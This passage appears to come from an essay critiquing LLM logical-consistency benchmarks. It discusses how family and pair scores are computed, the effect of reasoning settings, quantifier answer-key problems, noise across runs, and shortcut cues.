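The last four columns can't be pair scores, although the paper describes them that way. A pair score can't exceed the accuracy on either version, but o4-mini's 99.1% on negation flips is higher than its 98.6% on the base questions, and every family has a negation flip, so both figures cover the same families. The columns probably show how often the answers to the base question and the rewrite were consistent with each other, whether or not they were correct. The distinction matters little for GPT-5.4-mini, because it got only four base questions wrong.

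GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini did almost equally well on the base questions, but their family scores differ by 37 points. No single rewrite accounts for GPT-5.4-mini's family score of 60.3%. It failed 139 families, and the table's percentages imply about 163 mismatched answers, so most of the failed families contained only one mismatch.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.6% on the negation flip, which reverses the answer, but only 72.4% on the contrapositive and 84.6% on double negation, which keep it. Label-changing edits are therefore not inherently harder, although they were for the models tested on FOLIO. The amount of reasoning an edit adds probably matters more. A model can handle the negation flip by solving the base problem and reversing the answer, whereas the contrapositive requires it to work backwards from "it is raining" to "the ground can't be dry".

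### What more reasoning changed

Switching GPT-5.4-mini to the high reasoning setting raised its family score from 60.3% to 85.4%, mostly because it handled the contrapositive much better. Adding an instruction to think step by step to the prompt, without changing the setting, raised the score by only 1.4 points.

GPT-5.4 had a family score of 86.6% at both reasoning settings, but its results on two types of family changed greatly. With high reasoning, its pass rate rose from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations and fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier families, which use words such as "all" and "some". Without the quantifier families, its score would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

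On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it. All of these answers were wrong according to the answer key, including 24 on base questions. Gu and Chen attribute them to excessive caution.

Some of the gold answers could also be wrong. In standard logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorn is white. If a gold answer depends on inferring "some" from "all" and the question doesn't state that the things exist, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to give it. The paper doesn't print any of the quantifier questions, so readers can't check whether they have this problem.

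### What a family score can miss

Random variation between runs can raise a flip rate, and it can also make a model fail a family. Thomas and Thomas checked for this by asking each question eight times. They counted an error on a rewording as systematic if at most a quarter of the answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had systematic errors on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 37.5% when they included less consistent errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. So chance accounted for only about 2 points for each model. The CRTBench results have no such check, and the margin of about 5 points that Gu and Chen give for GPT-5.4-mini's family score covers only uncertainty from the choice of families.

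A model can also pass by using a simple cue. In the rain family, a model could answer "no" if the question contains an odd number of "not"s and "yes" otherwise. It would get all five versions right without using the rule about rain, though it would fail the dog family. On the slur test, even a classifier with only six features, such as whether a comment contains a negation, labelled both comments correctly in 59% of Yadav and Bhardwaj's pairs.

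Finally, wrong gold answers lower family scores even more than pair scores. If 1% of gold answers are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect reader scores 95% on families of five. Of 15 sampled rewordings that GPT-4o wrote for *FormInv*, 7 were wrong, typically because they turned a one-way statement into an "if and only if".

Thomas and Thomas look for such errors by flagging rewordings that most models get wrong even though they got the original right. They flagged four rewordings among the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an existing mathematics test. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models. But their rule flags a rewording when at least three of the four models fail it, so removing it can hurt only a model that was alone in giving the stated answer. The new ranking is fairer only if the four rewordings are wrong, and a vote among models can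 also flag hard but valid ones.
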